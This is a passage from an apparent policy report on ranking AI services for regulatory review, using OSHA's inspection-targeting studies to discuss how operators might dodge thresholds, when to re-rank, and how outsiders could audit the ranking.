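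The doubling is not a reliable forecast for AI. OSHA had injury logs that employers must keep by law, checked a random sample of them, and fined companies for inaccurate answers. No AI regulator has comparable data. OSHA can also cite and fine companies for violations its inspectors find, whereas reading more conversations prevents harm only if the operator changes something.

A regulator could still copy the lottery. It could randomly draw 20 of 40 small endpoints with similar expected harm for extra testing, then measure harm at all 40 with the same random reviews. The comparison would be informative for fairly common harms but nearly useless for very rare ones.

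### How operators and users might respond

Once operators know how a regulator ranks them, they may try to lower their rank without reducing harm. Johnson and colleagues tested for this at OSHA. A workplace just above the cut-off was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next than one just below it, so managers had a reason to under-report injuries. But they found no unusual cluster of workplaces just below the cut-off. They suggest that the cut-off was hard to aim for because it usually changed every year and applied to injury rates from two years earlier.

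Among workplaces that were not inspected, those just above the cut-off had no fewer injuries the following year than those just below it, so the threat of an inspection had no visible effect on safety. This weakens the common argument that random inspections make everyone more careful. The stronger reason to keep some reviews random is the information they provide.

The OSHA finding is documented, but how AI companies and their users would respond is conjecture. There is reason to expect more avoidance than at OSHA, since the main legal thresholds for AI are public and stay the same for years. A developer planning to train a model with 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations could stop at 0.99 × 10²⁵ and escape the EU's presumption of systemic risk, and the 6% cut would hardly weaken the model. An outsider could look for models clustered just below the threshold, although a handful could end up there by chance.

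An operator could also split a service to avoid oversight. Under China's draft rules, a companion app with 1.2 million registered users would need an assessment, but two apps with 600,000 each might not, if both also stayed under the monthly limit. The US government's inventories show how easily analysts lose track of systems that agencies split or rename, but they don't show that any agency did so to avoid oversight. Adding up users by operator and by underlying model would reveal most splits.

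Users may also move to another service when one adds restrictions. When X restricted Grok's image editing on the social network, people could still make sexual images in Grok's own app, though the number who switched to the app because of the restrictions is not documented. Suppose stricter filters cut harmful events at the general chatbot (A) from 5,000 to 4,000 a month, but 800 of those 1,000 events reappear at the small host of open models (E). A's count would fall by 20%, but the combined total would fall by only 200 events a month. The team should therefore check the less-watched endpoints whenever it tightens the rules at a popular one.

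### Events that should trigger a new ranking

A full review every three months would catch gradual changes. Some events shouldn't wait that long:

| Event | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| The operator changes the model | Harm rate, with a new minimum sample |
| The endpoint gains a tool or feature, such as payments or image editing | Possible harms and their severity weights |
| Users or output double within a month | Exposure |
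| A new group starts using it, such as schoolchildren | Harm rate and severity weights |
| Complaints cluster | Harm rate, after grouping complaints by cause |
| Another endpoint on the same model has a serious incident | Harm rate at every endpoint that uses the model |
| The filter, complaint form or reviewers' instructions change | Whether new figures are comparable with old ones |

These triggers are suggestions, and none has been tested on AI services. The second would have put Grok under review in December 2025, before the number of images jumped.

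The trigger for complaints needs to account for how many endpoints the team is watching, or it will go off too often by chance. An endpoint that normally gets four complaints a month will get ten or more by chance about once in 120 months, so a team watching 100 such endpoints with a threshold of ten would see nearly one false alarm a month. With a threshold of 13, it would see about one every three years. The team could use the lower threshold for a quick look and the higher one for a new ranking.

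### How an outsider could judge the ranking

An auditor, journalist or member of parliament can't repeat the whole analysis but could ask for a few figures:

- the share of estimated harm that falls in the top tier, compared with a simpler ranking
- the number of serious incidents that first came to light elsewhere, and the tier each endpoint was in at the time
- the number of random reviews at each endpoint, and what they found
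- how often two reviewers agree about the same conversation
- the number of days between a trigger and the new ranking

In the invented example, the top tier (B, C and D) accounts for between 74% and 89% of expected harm, depending on E's unknown harm rate. The three endpoints with the most uses (A, B and C) account for between 65% and 79%. The elaborate ranking is better than ranking by usage, but only by about ten percentage points. If there were no gap, the team could rank by usage alone. The estimates should come from random reviews as far as possible, because figures from targeted reviews would be biased in favor of the ranking that chose the targets.

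Even a good score on the first measure covers only the endpoints on the list. *OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting Program Has Limitations on Targeting and Inspecting High-Risk Worksites* (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2012) found that OSHA's inspections had left out some of the industries and worksites with the most serious injuries. Reordering the list would not have fixed that. For AI, the second measure is the best check on such gaps, because a court case or news story about an unlisted endpoint shows that the inventory is incomplete.
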